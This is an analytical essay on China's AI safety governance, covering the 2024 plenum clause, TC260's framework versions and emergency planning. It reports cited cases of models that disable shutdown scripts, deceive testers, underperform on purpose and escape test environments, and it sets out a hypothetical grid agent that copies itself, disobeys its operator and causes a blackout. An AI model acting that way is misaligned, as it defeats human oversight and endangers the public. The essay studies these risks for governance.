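Some Western coverage took the decision and the guide as evidence that Xi feared a catastrophe. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) called the plenum his clearest signal yet that he took seriously the "doomers", who think unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence. It based this on the placement of AI beside biological hazards and natural disasters, and on two passages from the guide. One says that China should abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety, and the other that AI must always be controllable because it will determine the fate of all mankind. The article also reported a claim that Xi had personally edited the guide.

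The Economist based its view on more than the texts, since people who thought AI might threaten humanity clearly had access to the leadership. In July 2024 Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, said that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons. Xi had written to Yao in June to praise his work. Xue Lan, who chairs the state's expert committee on AI governance, also thought that AI might threaten the human race.

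Sceptical readers suspected that the language was economic boilerplate. Party documents contain many lines that keep the official story consistent or let the leadership show later that it had thought of a problem. On this view, listing AI safety oversight beside natural disasters commits nobody to anything, and the line about growth might not concern AI, since Xi has long told officials to stop pursuing growth at any cost.

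The text of question 97 partly resolves this doubt. The guide covers topics from social credit to weapons procurement, but the answer to this question is only about AI, and its sentence about growth names AI as a disruptive technology whose risks are hard to foresee. The compilers were plainly telling officials not to trade AI safety for growth.

But the sceptics are right about the vocabulary. "Extensive growth" (*cufang zengzhang*) is an economic term for growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital rather than using them better. It is the opposite of high-quality development, the paragraph's subject, and The Economist's "uninhibited growth" loses this meaning. The warning about developing first and governing later is familiar from arguments about industrial pollution. The compilers seem to have been thinking of a local government that lets factories pollute a river and pays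 to clean it up years later, which is a serious mistake but one that people survive and can correct.

The Economist's second passage combines ideas that are separate in the guide. The line about the destiny of mankind opens the third reason, on global governance, and leads to the observation that all countries care about AI regulation. The demand that AI be controllable appears in the introduction and the second reason, and the compilers do not derive either idea from the other. They also write that AI "bears on" (*youguan*) human destiny, which is strong but weaker than "determine". In question 99, on foreign affairs, they use a similar phrase common in Xi's diplomacy, "community of common destiny for humanity".

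The line about human destiny is still the hardest to dismiss as boilerplate, because the compilers could have argued for a leading role in global governance without it. It suggests they thought AI was unusually important for humanity as a whole, but not necessarily that it might cause human extinction, since a technology can also shape human destiny by making people rich.

Specialists on Chinese AI policy mostly took a position between these two. Sheehan's first reaction, quoted in Bit Wise, was that the clause was a big deal and "the clearest indication we've seen" of concern about AI safety among the top leaders. By late August, Sheehan called the picture mixed and thought it unclear which risks the Party meant. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in the talk *AI Policy in China*, described the clause as one of the strongest public signals of such concern, but said its implementation remained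 to be seen. These judgements hold up well because they are about AI safety in general. The leadership had accepted that AI could do enough public harm to need its own system of oversight, and that the state should build that system before the harm occurred. Neither the decision nor question 97 extends this concern to extinction.

The proposed remedy, governing AI while developing it, also limits what the line about growth can mean in practice, because it rules out halting development as well as waiting for an accident before acting. This is sensible for most harms, since regulators learn by watching real products. But if a system has escaped human control, even a prompt response may be too late, and the proposal identifies no level of danger at which developers should stop.

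Officials also heard different advice. The Economist reports that earlier in 2024 Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, used an old Party slogan to argue for faster progress, calling development, including in AI, China's greatest source of security. A week before the plenum ended, the official in charge of drafting an AI law warned against putting either safety or expediency first.

### What the decision obliges ministries to do by 2029

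Item 3 of the decision sets a deadline of October 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic, for completing all of its reform tasks. Item 57 makes Party committees at every level responsible for carrying out reforms in their regions and departments. Item 60 requires them to set tasks and timelines and to assign each reform to a competent department with defined responsibilities. It also provides for inspections of the major reforms.

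A ministry cannot ignore the AI clause, because its officials would have to answer to the Party, which controls promotions and discipline. By October 2029, some department has to be able to report that an oversight system for AI safety exists.

The Central Committee leaves almost entirely open what that system must do. It sets no requirements for companies and does not specify which AI systems should be monitored. A ministry could meet the deadline by introducing compulsory tests that the most capable models must pass before their developers may use them, even inside a laboratory. Voluntary standards and a rule about labelling AI-generated videos could perhaps also meet it. Both would be oversight systems, but only the first would do much to prevent a catastrophe. Item 4 does favour firmer rules, since it calls for a solid legal basis for all major reforms, but an AI law was still in preparation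 in late 2026.

Under item 60 of the decision, reforms are judged by how well they perform, what they deliver and how satisfied the public is. This test works better for food safety, where people notice when they fall ill, than for rare catastrophes. Until a catastrophe happened, the public could be satisfied with a system that did nothing to prevent it.

The decision's rules for officials' careers also favour development. In item 58, the Central Committee criticises officials who lack the willingness or courage to deliver. It also repeats the "three distinctions", a policy of treating some mistakes, such as unwitting errors made "in pursuing development", more leniently than deliberate violations. An official who approves a risky AI project in good faith can hope for leniency, while one who delays a promising project for further tests may look timid. These incentives apply to AI even though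 the drafters were thinking of officials in general, who had become afraid to act during years of anti-corruption campaigns.

The clause names no ministry, so its practical meaning also depends on which agency takes charge. The Economist describes agencies competing for that role in 2024. The industry ministry had told researchers to test models for threats to humans, while the science ministry and the economic planners wanted faster development. Most security officials considered falling behind the United States a bigger risk than AI itself. If that account is right, putting the national security apparatus in charge of AI safety would not necessarily have made policy more cautious.

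### What had followed by late 2026

The first result was the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024, within two months of the plenum. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics, links the framework to the plenum's call and describes the document as a nonbinding roadmap, or even a wish list.

Sheehan had suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, which test advanced models. One, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had appeared by early 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it promising because it gave more prominence to experts who seemed genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session, where top leaders hear from experts, that AI posed unprecedented risks. He called for technology monitoring, early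 warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, judged this much more specific than the plenum's wording.

Binding law moved more slowly. The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, and AI Safety in China took this as a sign of continued attention to the subject. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found this call only slightly more specific than the commission's brief reference a year earlier.

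In practice, the authorities worked mostly on everyday harms. In July 2026, Richard Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that they had started building a safety benchmark for AI models to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement grew stricter that year mainly because of rules for particular sectors and for labelling AI-generated content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) names Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps that the CAC penalised over labels.

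Loss of control had meanwhile entered official discussion. AI Safety in China summarises a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it is unlikely in the near term. Ranking by near-term likelihood is defensible for ordinary risks but works badly for irreversible ones, because preparations that wait for warning signs may not be finished in time.

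More than two years after the plenum, the government had many parts of an oversight system but had not combined them into one. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was still calling for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). In November, officials announced plans for safety standards covering AI systems from development to deployment. The news service AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no date for the standards in the reports it summarised, which left the 2029 deadline as the only firm one.

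## The AI Safety Governance Framework and the entry of loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published on 9 September 2024 and has revised each September since, gives loss of control its own entry in an official list of AI risks. The CAC, the regulator behind the chatbot rules, guides TC260's work on it. TC260 released the second version jointly with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre. That version's acknowledgements list many contributors, including government-linked technical bodies, universities, Alibaba and Huawei (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). The third version, dated 14 September 2026, involved the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

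The framework is non-binding guidance. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the transcript of a state television interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, even though it isn't law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since the chatbot measures, and the framework's yearly updates maintain the agency's influence in the meantime.

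The framework could also be diplomacy, since TC260 wrote the first version to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and provides an official English text. But Sheehan and Singer think the main audience is domestic, because TC260 released the second version at China's own cybersecurity week and the first had already led to Chinese technical standards. If they are right, the framework is fair evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers worry about.

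TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) states the coordination principle at the start, as a commitment to "putting equal emphasis on development and security". It then gives priority to the innovative development of AI and makes preventing risk "the starting point and ultimate goal". *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps all three statements, and its Chinese text calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). An official could quote these lines to support either releasing a model or holding it back.

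### Twenty-six risks, with loss of control last

The first version sorts 26 risks into two groups of 13. One group covers inherent risks, which come from models, data and systems and include untraceable reasoning, poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. TC260 also puts foreign export controls in this group, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

The other group contains application risks in four domains. The cyberspace domain covers false content, leaks and hacking. The real-world domain covers crime, weapons, and accidents in sectors such as energy and transport. In the cognitive domain, TC260 lists propaganda and "information cocoons", in which people see only what already suits them. The ethical domain begins with discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order and ends with loss of control.

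The weapons entry warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It also covers cyber weapons. The loss-of-control entry describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". In the official English text, these two entries compare with the main ones on content and ideology as follows:

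| Entry in version 1.0 | Domain | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of dual-use technologies, including weapons of mass destruction | Real world | 64 |
| AI becoming uncontrollable | Ethical | 32 |
| Information and content safety, including "ideological security" | Cyberspace | 54 |
| Information cocoons | Cognitive | 50 |
| Cognitive warfare | Cognitive | 60 |

The framework devotes 96 words to catastrophic risks and 164 to content risks. Word counts are a crude measure, and ideological security is only a passing mention in a longer entry, but the gap is much smaller than in TC260's standard for chatbots, which has no test for loss of control.

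The official English is a little more alarming than the Chinese. It states that "there is a risk" of AI doing these things, whereas China Media Project translates the Chinese as "it is not ruled out" that AI could do them. China Media Project also calls the entry a "final flourish" on a list of mostly practical, current problems, which seems a fair description of version 1.0. That version treats loss of control as a remote possibility and lists it under ethics, alongside changing views on employment, fertility and education.

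### Version 2.0: a new principle

TC260 published the second version on 15 September 2025, explaining that AI had advanced "beyond expectation". The new version added a fifth governance principle to the original four, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (*kexin yingyong, fangfan shikong*). A new appendix on trustworthy AI calls for a system of human control at critical stages "to ensure that humans retain the final decision-making authority". The risk entry now includes sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence, as translated in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

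*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the Chinese word *shikong* for AI in the Chinese literature. In ordinary use, the word can mean that something stops working according to rules or human wishes, or that people lose the ability to manage it. A robot arm that swings the wrong way is *shikong* in the first sense.

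The framework's English text uses "loss of control" just as loosely. Version 1.0 also applies the phrase to failures in finance, energy and transport systems after misuse or an attack, and version 2.0 applies it to terrorists getting hold of knowledge about weapons. Counting TC260's mentions of loss of control would therefore exaggerate its concern about AI escaping human authority.

The fifth principle does seem to concern that larger danger. Hong Yanqing, a professor of cybersecurity at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary on version 2.0 that the principle guards against runaway risks to human survival and development. Hong counts the discussion of extreme risks among the most important updates because it brought existential risks "into policy considerations", in Sheehan and Singer's translation. The commentary has no official force, but regulators often rely on such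 commentaries to tell companies what a document means.

### Grading, weapons and open models

The second version also introduced a scale for grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels, from low to "extremely serious", and three criteria: where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The intelligence criterion matters because it concerns what a model can do, whereas the chatbot rules base checks on whether a service can sway public opinion. Version 1.0 had already proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but TC260 gave no figure.

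TC260 explained the weapons risk in more detail than before. The AI Safety Governance Framework says that training data may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that some systems use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while answering. It warns that extremists could exploit both. One of its countermeasures is to exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training.

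This remedy was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words, and it fits the new description badly. A model that was never trained on a dangerous document can still retrieve one if it is allowed to search. Version 1.0 also included tracing what people use AI systems for, which would help with a service that runs on the developer's own computers but would do little about a model that anyone can download.

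Downloadable models, usually called open-source or open-weight, were another new subject in 2025. Sheehan and Singer call TC260's discussion of these models' risks the first authoritative one in China. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model can spread to every product built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models.'" Its only countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

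An obvious reason for this restraint is that the Chinese government has generally supported open models, and Chinese developers have released many of them. A strong measure, such as withholding the weights of a dangerous model, would conflict with that support. The 2026 version describes the problem more frankly, noting that users can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer can't repair every copy. According to the presenter of Wen's television interview, it also specifies prohibited acts in downloading and using open models. Because the framework is guidance, it can't impose penalties for them.

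Version 2.0 put the wider effects of AI on society into a third category, "derivative" risks. These include falling demand for labour, pressure on electricity and water supplies, emotional dependence on chatbots, and AI that competes with people for control. Loss of control, previously listed under ethics, was now grouped with more serious harms, though most of them build up slowly.

### Version 3.0: models that resist being shut down

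In the preface to the 2026 version, TC260 writes that AI has already begun to accelerate its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. It says that whether the speed and direction of this progress will go beyond what people can foresee and control "needs attention and vigilance" (literal translation).

The list of inherent risks now includes models whose behaviour departs from expectations. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's orders. A box beside the text cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and got into real outside systems.

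The 2024 framework mentioned acquiring resources without permission only as speculation, at the end of its ethics list. TC260 now treats it as a defect that engineers have observed, and lists it fourth among the safety risks of models, after hallucinations, weak safeguards and injection attacks. It lists full escape from human control separately, under derivative risks, as a more distant possibility. This separation makes sense because a company can look for the early signs in its own models without deciding whether AI might one day seize power.

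The principles of version 3.0 also include the word "catastrophic": TC260 wants China to "actively study" internationally agreed norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks (*zainanxing fengxian*). The principles set no deadline for this study and do not define a catastrophe. They list human survival and development among the things to protect, which version 1.0 did not.

### Does the framework rank human survival?

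Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave the most ambitious account of version 2.0 in a commentary on the CAC's website. As Jiang reports it, Wang saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang says the framework is meant to defend three bottom lines: state security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A commentary creates no duties, but by publishing this one, the CAC at least accepted human survival as a proper concern of AI policy.

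Wang puts the three together without explaining what officials should do if they conflict. The framework doesn't resolve this either. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, in that order. Version 3.0 lists the public's rights first, then the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. The drafters more likely arranged this list by scale, from the individual to humanity, than by priority, since a body under the CAC is unlikely to have meant to rank national security below the rights of individual users.

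For much of what the framework covers, officials don't need to rank political security against other concerns. Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control, so even an official who cares only about political security has a reason to prevent it.

In the harder cases, protecting the state increases the danger to everyone. After a serious accident with a secret model, for example, other countries might need the details to avoid repeating it, while security officials might want to keep them from a rival. In a race with the United States, a government may think that falling behind threatens national security, even though faster development leaves less time for testing. TC260 supports sharing information about threats and cooperating internationally, but it gives officials no rule for choosing in either case, whereas the older doctrine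 puts political security first.

### From the risk to the off switch

Version 1.0 groups its technical measures under the same domains as its risks. Loss of control falls under ethics, which has two measures. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas that affect public safety or health with "high-efficient emergency management and control measures".

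Neither measure mentions self-replication or the seizure of resources. The second measure is relevant, but whether it applies depends on where people use the system. A laboratory testing a new model on its own computers is not in any of the key sectors, although dangerous behaviour might well appear there first.

TC260 also spreads responsibility thinly, addressing the technical measures to developers, service providers and users together. Its clearest instruction about control is that users in key sectors, such as hospitals and power companies, should keep AI under human authorisation and be able to return quickly to manual methods after an accident. Developers should "come up with effective and reliable alignment algorithms", or methods of training a model to act on human values. Researchers have worked on such methods for years, with imperfect results.

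In Version 2.0, TC260 suggests a more specific remedy for "extreme situations": "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", which would let a person halt a system at once. These are sensible and would probably stop most malfunctions. But an off switch works only if the model can't interfere with it, and the appendix's sentence about human control at critical stages doesn't identify who should set it up.

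One click may not stop a model that can edit the script meant to shut it down. In a box in version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour raises new problems for interrupting a system and for trusting the results of safety tests. The 2026 framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The appendix is nine pages long in Chinese, longer than the chapter on technical countermeasures.

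Version 1.0 of the framework has no test of whether a model would interfere with its off switch. A useful test would give the model a reason to avoid being stopped and count how often it interferes. Under Version 1.0, developers should test their models regularly, but they define the objectives and write the rules themselves. In 2025 TC260 was still recommending that China establish a system for assessing AI safety, and Sheehan and Singer judged that Chinese evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind American work.

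Version 1.0 of the framework asks service providers to report safety incidents to the authorities and to reserve the right to cut off abusive users. It sets no penalty for a developer whose model can't be stopped, and as guidance, it couldn't impose one. An inspector might use the framework as a standard, like Wen's ruler, but could punish someone only under another rule.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a more exact risk management framework, which Wang's laboratory published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and names tests for some of them. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. This framework is also voluntary, but a developer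 who follows it knows which results should stop the work.

### What has reached the standards

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft map of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that such plans included frontier risks. The standards that followed that year dealt with other subjects. Those on labelling AI-generated content were among the first to take effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the first national standards on AI security, including the content standard for chatbots, addressed current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

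Binding law added little. The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risk monitoring and assessment but creates no new obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's guide to AI emergencies, from the same autumn, doesn't explicitly address frontier risks either. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing these rules for a June 2026 conference, concluded that they mainly target content and security harms rather than catastrophes. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each frontier developer commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model becomes dangerously capable.

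Seventeen companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. An updated text in July 2025 included a request that signatories assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues cite a report that DeepSeek had tested whether its models could replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell what it found or whether any result would have delayed a release.

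Further activity in 2026 was mostly preparatory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its benchmark. In May, TC260 issued ethics guidelines that call for human control and intervention at key stages of AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document", so they are no more binding than the framework. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 had also invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Such a standard could matter a great deal if regulators attached duties to the highest grade.

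Part of the delay is probably technical, since a standard needs a test that different assessors can repeat, and testing for loss of control is a young science. The politics may also be unsettled. An analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

Loss of control is most likely to enter China's AI standards through work on agents, and may first appear there as rules on what an agent is permitted to do and how people can stop it. TC260 made agent safety one of six priorities for its 2026 standards work, after several government agencies issued warnings about OpenClaw, a popular agent. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a report that proposes eight new standards for agents, six of them for the next year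 or two. The report is mostly about leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Companies have commercial reasons to want both, because customers won't trust an agent that ignores instructions.

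## AI incidents in China's emergency planning

Emergency plans set out what officials should do when preventive measures, such as standards for agents, fail to stop an accident. China's emergency planning has included AI since 2025, at first in only a few words.

### Xi's request for an emergency system

On 25 April 2025, Xi called for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response at the Politburo's first study session on AI since October 2018. According to the official summary, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said AI brings an unprecedented opportunity as well as "unprecedented risks and challenges", and asked for faster work on laws and ethical rules.

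One of the six paragraphs summarising the speech covers risk, and it makes up about an eighth of the summary's words in CSET's translation. Xi spent most of the rest on high-end chips and basic software, industrial uses of AI, computing power, funding, education and help for poorer countries. The headline mentions self-reliance, applications and orderly development, but not risk. "Unprecedented" translates two words in the Chinese text, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* prints beside the English: *qiansuoweiyou* (never existed before) for the opportunities and *qiansuoweiyu* (never met before) for the risks.

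Analysts disagreed about how much had changed since 2018. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks unprecedented, and that such summaries usually contain only a sentence or two on safety. But leaders had already asked for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2018, and Wagner and Zhou concluded that Xi gave existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. Helen Toner of CSET was struck mostly by the continuity. The summary did not mention large language models, agents or superintelligence, and the invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a computer vision specialist.

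The new wording appears to come from the Emergency Response Law, which covers floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. "Monitoring and early warning" and "emergency response and rescue" are both chapter headings in that law. Xi seems to have wanted officials to handle AI through the emergency system they already had. ChinaTalk suggests a more ambitious origin. The China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated documents at the Paris AI summit that proposed early warning thresholds for systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and Xue Lan, the state's adviser on AI governance, had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. Both may have influenced Xi, but he used neither "catastrophic" nor "existential". The same wording later entered the 15th Five-Year Plan.

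China's May 2025 national security white paper promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for emerging technologies such as AI, in the translation that Zhang and colleagues quote. The term "agile governance" comes from Chinese public administration research, including work by Xue, which argues that bureaucratic regulators struggle to keep up with fast technical change. Tiered management means stricter control of more dangerous systems. The white paper's sentence fairly summarizes what an emergency system for AI would need, but it sets no tiers or response times.

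### One mention in the national plan

The Central Committee and the State Council had issued the National Emergency Response Plan on 25 February 2025, two months before Xi spoke. It replaced a plan from 2005. The new plan's opening cites both the holistic approach to national security and the coordination of development and security, and calls for officials to prepare for extreme cases.

Zhang and colleagues treat the plan as strong evidence that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. They write that it lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention".

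The Chinese text supports a weaker conclusion. The plan mentions AI safety once, at the end of a long list of things that local governments and ministries should monitor. The list includes earthquakes and epidemics, but also traffic, crop pests, food safety and unusual movements in finance. "Mass monitoring and prevention" (*qunce qunfang*) means that ordinary people help professionals watch for hazards, and does not refer to mass disasters.

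AI is also missing from the plan's definition of emergencies. The plan divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents, which include terrorism and protests. Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents count as accidents, alongside fires and nuclear accidents. The lists are not exhaustive, so an AI failure could easily fall into one of these categories.

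The omission leaves AI without a lead agency. The plan assigns natural disasters and workplace accidents to the Ministry of Emergency Management, epidemics to the National Health Commission, and cyber, data and information incidents to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Office, the Party side of the CAC. An AI incident would probably go to the last of these, which already regulates chatbot output.

The plan's procedure is the same for most kinds of emergency:

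| Step | What should happen | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Pool information and look for early signs of trouble | Local governments and ministries |
| Grading | Sort incidents into four grades: ordinary, fairly major, major and especially major | The State Council or a ministry it chooses writes the criteria |
| Warning | Issue a blue, yellow, orange or red alert, according to urgency and likely harm | Governments from county level upwards |
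| Command | Direct the response at the level that matches the grade | Counties for ordinary incidents, cities for fairly major ones, provinces for the top two grades, with a national headquarters if necessary |
| Response | Rescue, evacuate, close areas and requisition property | The commanding Party committee and government, with help from ministries |
| Review | Establish causes, losses and responsibility | Local authorities, or a State Council team for the highest grade |

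Two other rules in the plan are useful for rare catastrophes. Officials must immediately report any incident that could grow into a major one, whatever its current grade. For low-probability, high-risk extreme events, they must "decisively" raise the response level.

The authorities may also halt production, business and transport once they have issued a warning, so the plan clearly lets security override growth in an emergency. It does not clearly establish which takes priority in the months or years before an emergency, when a developer is deciding whether to build or release a dangerous system.

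### How officials would grade an AI incident

The most exact thresholds come from the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for Japanese companies in China, sets out the main criteria. Meeting any one of them is enough:

| Harm | Fairly major | Major | Especially major |
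|---|---|---|---|
| Complete failure of critical infrastructure | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| Failure of its main functions | 2 hours | 3 hours | 24 hours |
| Leak of personal information | 1 million people | 10 million people | 100 million people |
| Direct economic loss | 5 million yuan | 20 million yuan | 100 million yuan |
| Illegal content on the home page of a hacked site | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 6 hours |

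An incident also reaches the top grade if it affects more than half of a province's population, or disrupts transport and utilities for more than 10 million people, according to Mondaq's *China's new cyber incident reporting rules*.

In the last row of the table, the grade rises with the importance of the site, and the highest grade requires an attack on a site such as a provincial government portal or a central news site. If hackers keep illegal content on such a site's home page for six hours, the incident gets the same grade as a six-hour failure of critical infrastructure. A hundred thousand reposts of the content on social media would also qualify it for that grade. The CAC's criteria therefore allow an incident to reach the top grade because of political or other banned content, whereas loss of control over an AI system counts only through the damage it causes.

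TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, comes closer to grading AI incidents as such. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and four levels of severity. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists grading criteria that include the importance of the affected service and its data, and the seriousness of business losses. A model's ability to resist its operator isn't among the criteria listed there. The guide is only advisory, whereas the reporting rules carry penalties.

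### An agent in the power grid

Suppose a provincial grid company uses an AI agent to schedule maintenance. The agent copies itself to rented servers in other provinces, stops obeying its operator and shuts down substations, cutting power to twelve million people for seven hours.

The control room would notice the blackout at once. The company would have to report it even if no hacker was involved, because the CAC's official explanation of the rules lists software defects and failures among the causes of a cybersecurity incident. The blackout would clearly fall in the top grade, because its length and the number of people affected both exceed the thresholds for that grade.

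The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, as translated by China Law Library, require the company to tell its supervising agency and the police within one hour. Under the power sector's cybersecurity rules, the supervising agency is the National Energy Administration or one of its branches. For an incident this serious, the agency then has half an hour to inform the national cyberspace and police authorities. The national authorities should therefore know within 90 minutes of the company's discovery, even if the cause is still unknown, because the company can report the basic facts first and add the rest later.

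The company has good reason to comply. According to JETRO, if a company breaches its security duties under the revised Cybersecurity Law and causes serious damage, it can be fined up to 10 million yuan and a responsible individual up to 1 million. Companies that took sensible precautions and reported on time can receive lighter penalties or none.

The provincial Party committee and government would take command. They could warn neighbouring areas by text message and broadcast. The plan also provides for gongs, whistles and door-to-door visits where electronic warnings don't reach, which would be useful in a blackout. Energy agencies and the State Grid company should already have emergency generation and repair crews ready. Engineers would disconnect the agent from the control network and run the substations by hand.

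Officials would normally hold a press conference within 24 hours. If the national authorities took over, the Party's Central Propaganda Department could organise the release of information with the lead agency. The plan calls for prompt and accurate information but also for "guidance" of public opinion, so political security is part of the response to any large accident.

The company would have to give the authorities a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident, and a State Council team would investigate separately. This is a good system for handling the blackout itself, because the chain of command is clear, the deadlines are short, and the agencies involved have dealt with power failures before.

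### The copies on other servers

The system would handle the agent less well. The agent might have copied itself weeks before the blackout, when no one had lost power or money. Under the CAC's thresholds, the copying alone would be at most an ordinary incident, which companies do not have to report. The duty to report incidents that could become major would help only if someone noticed the copies and recognized that risk.

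TC260's guide recommends automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. This works when the model runs on the provider's own computers, but the provider could not monitor a copy on someone else's server. The Emergency Response Law defines an emergency as a sudden event, which fits a blackout much better than an agent that gathers passwords for a month.

China assigns emergency command by location, but the copies of the AI have no single location. A national headquarters could coordinate the provinces, though it would need to know where to look. It could not reach copies on foreign servers without help from other governments and companies. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) calls for direct channels through which American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. Such channels would help here if they existed before the blackout.

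The damage could also spread beyond the power sector. In a report on global AI governance, the World Internet Conference warns that failures in AI components could spread between energy, transport, finance and communications. The emergency services use AI as well. In *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model*, Jiang (2025) quotes a ministry official who called the Jiu'an model the "intelligent brain" of the national emergency command headquarters. A rogue agent in the grid would not necessarily affect Jiu'an, but commanders would need to be able to work without the model.

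China's emergency system covers epidemics, which spread across provinces before most people notice them, as well as visible, local events. Doctors can usually develop a test for a new virus and trace its spread through contact between people. Copies of an AI model could be harder to trace, because they may look like any other large file and a capable agent could hide or change them when investigators started searching.

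The hardest decision would be when to end the response. Under the plan, the authority that started the response ends it once the threat is under control or gone. With power restored and factories waiting to reopen, provincial leaders would be under pressure to declare it over, even though a single surviving copy of the AI system could cause another emergency. The plan then calls for compensation, reconstruction and a review of lessons learned. That order makes sense for a blackout, but after a permanent loss of human control there might be no recovery phase.

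### Frontier safety policies as fire codes

Zhang and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2025, focus on what happens before an emergency. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. China already requires checks before release and reports after incidents, but they find that its measures for reducing catastrophic risk during research and development are underdeveloped.

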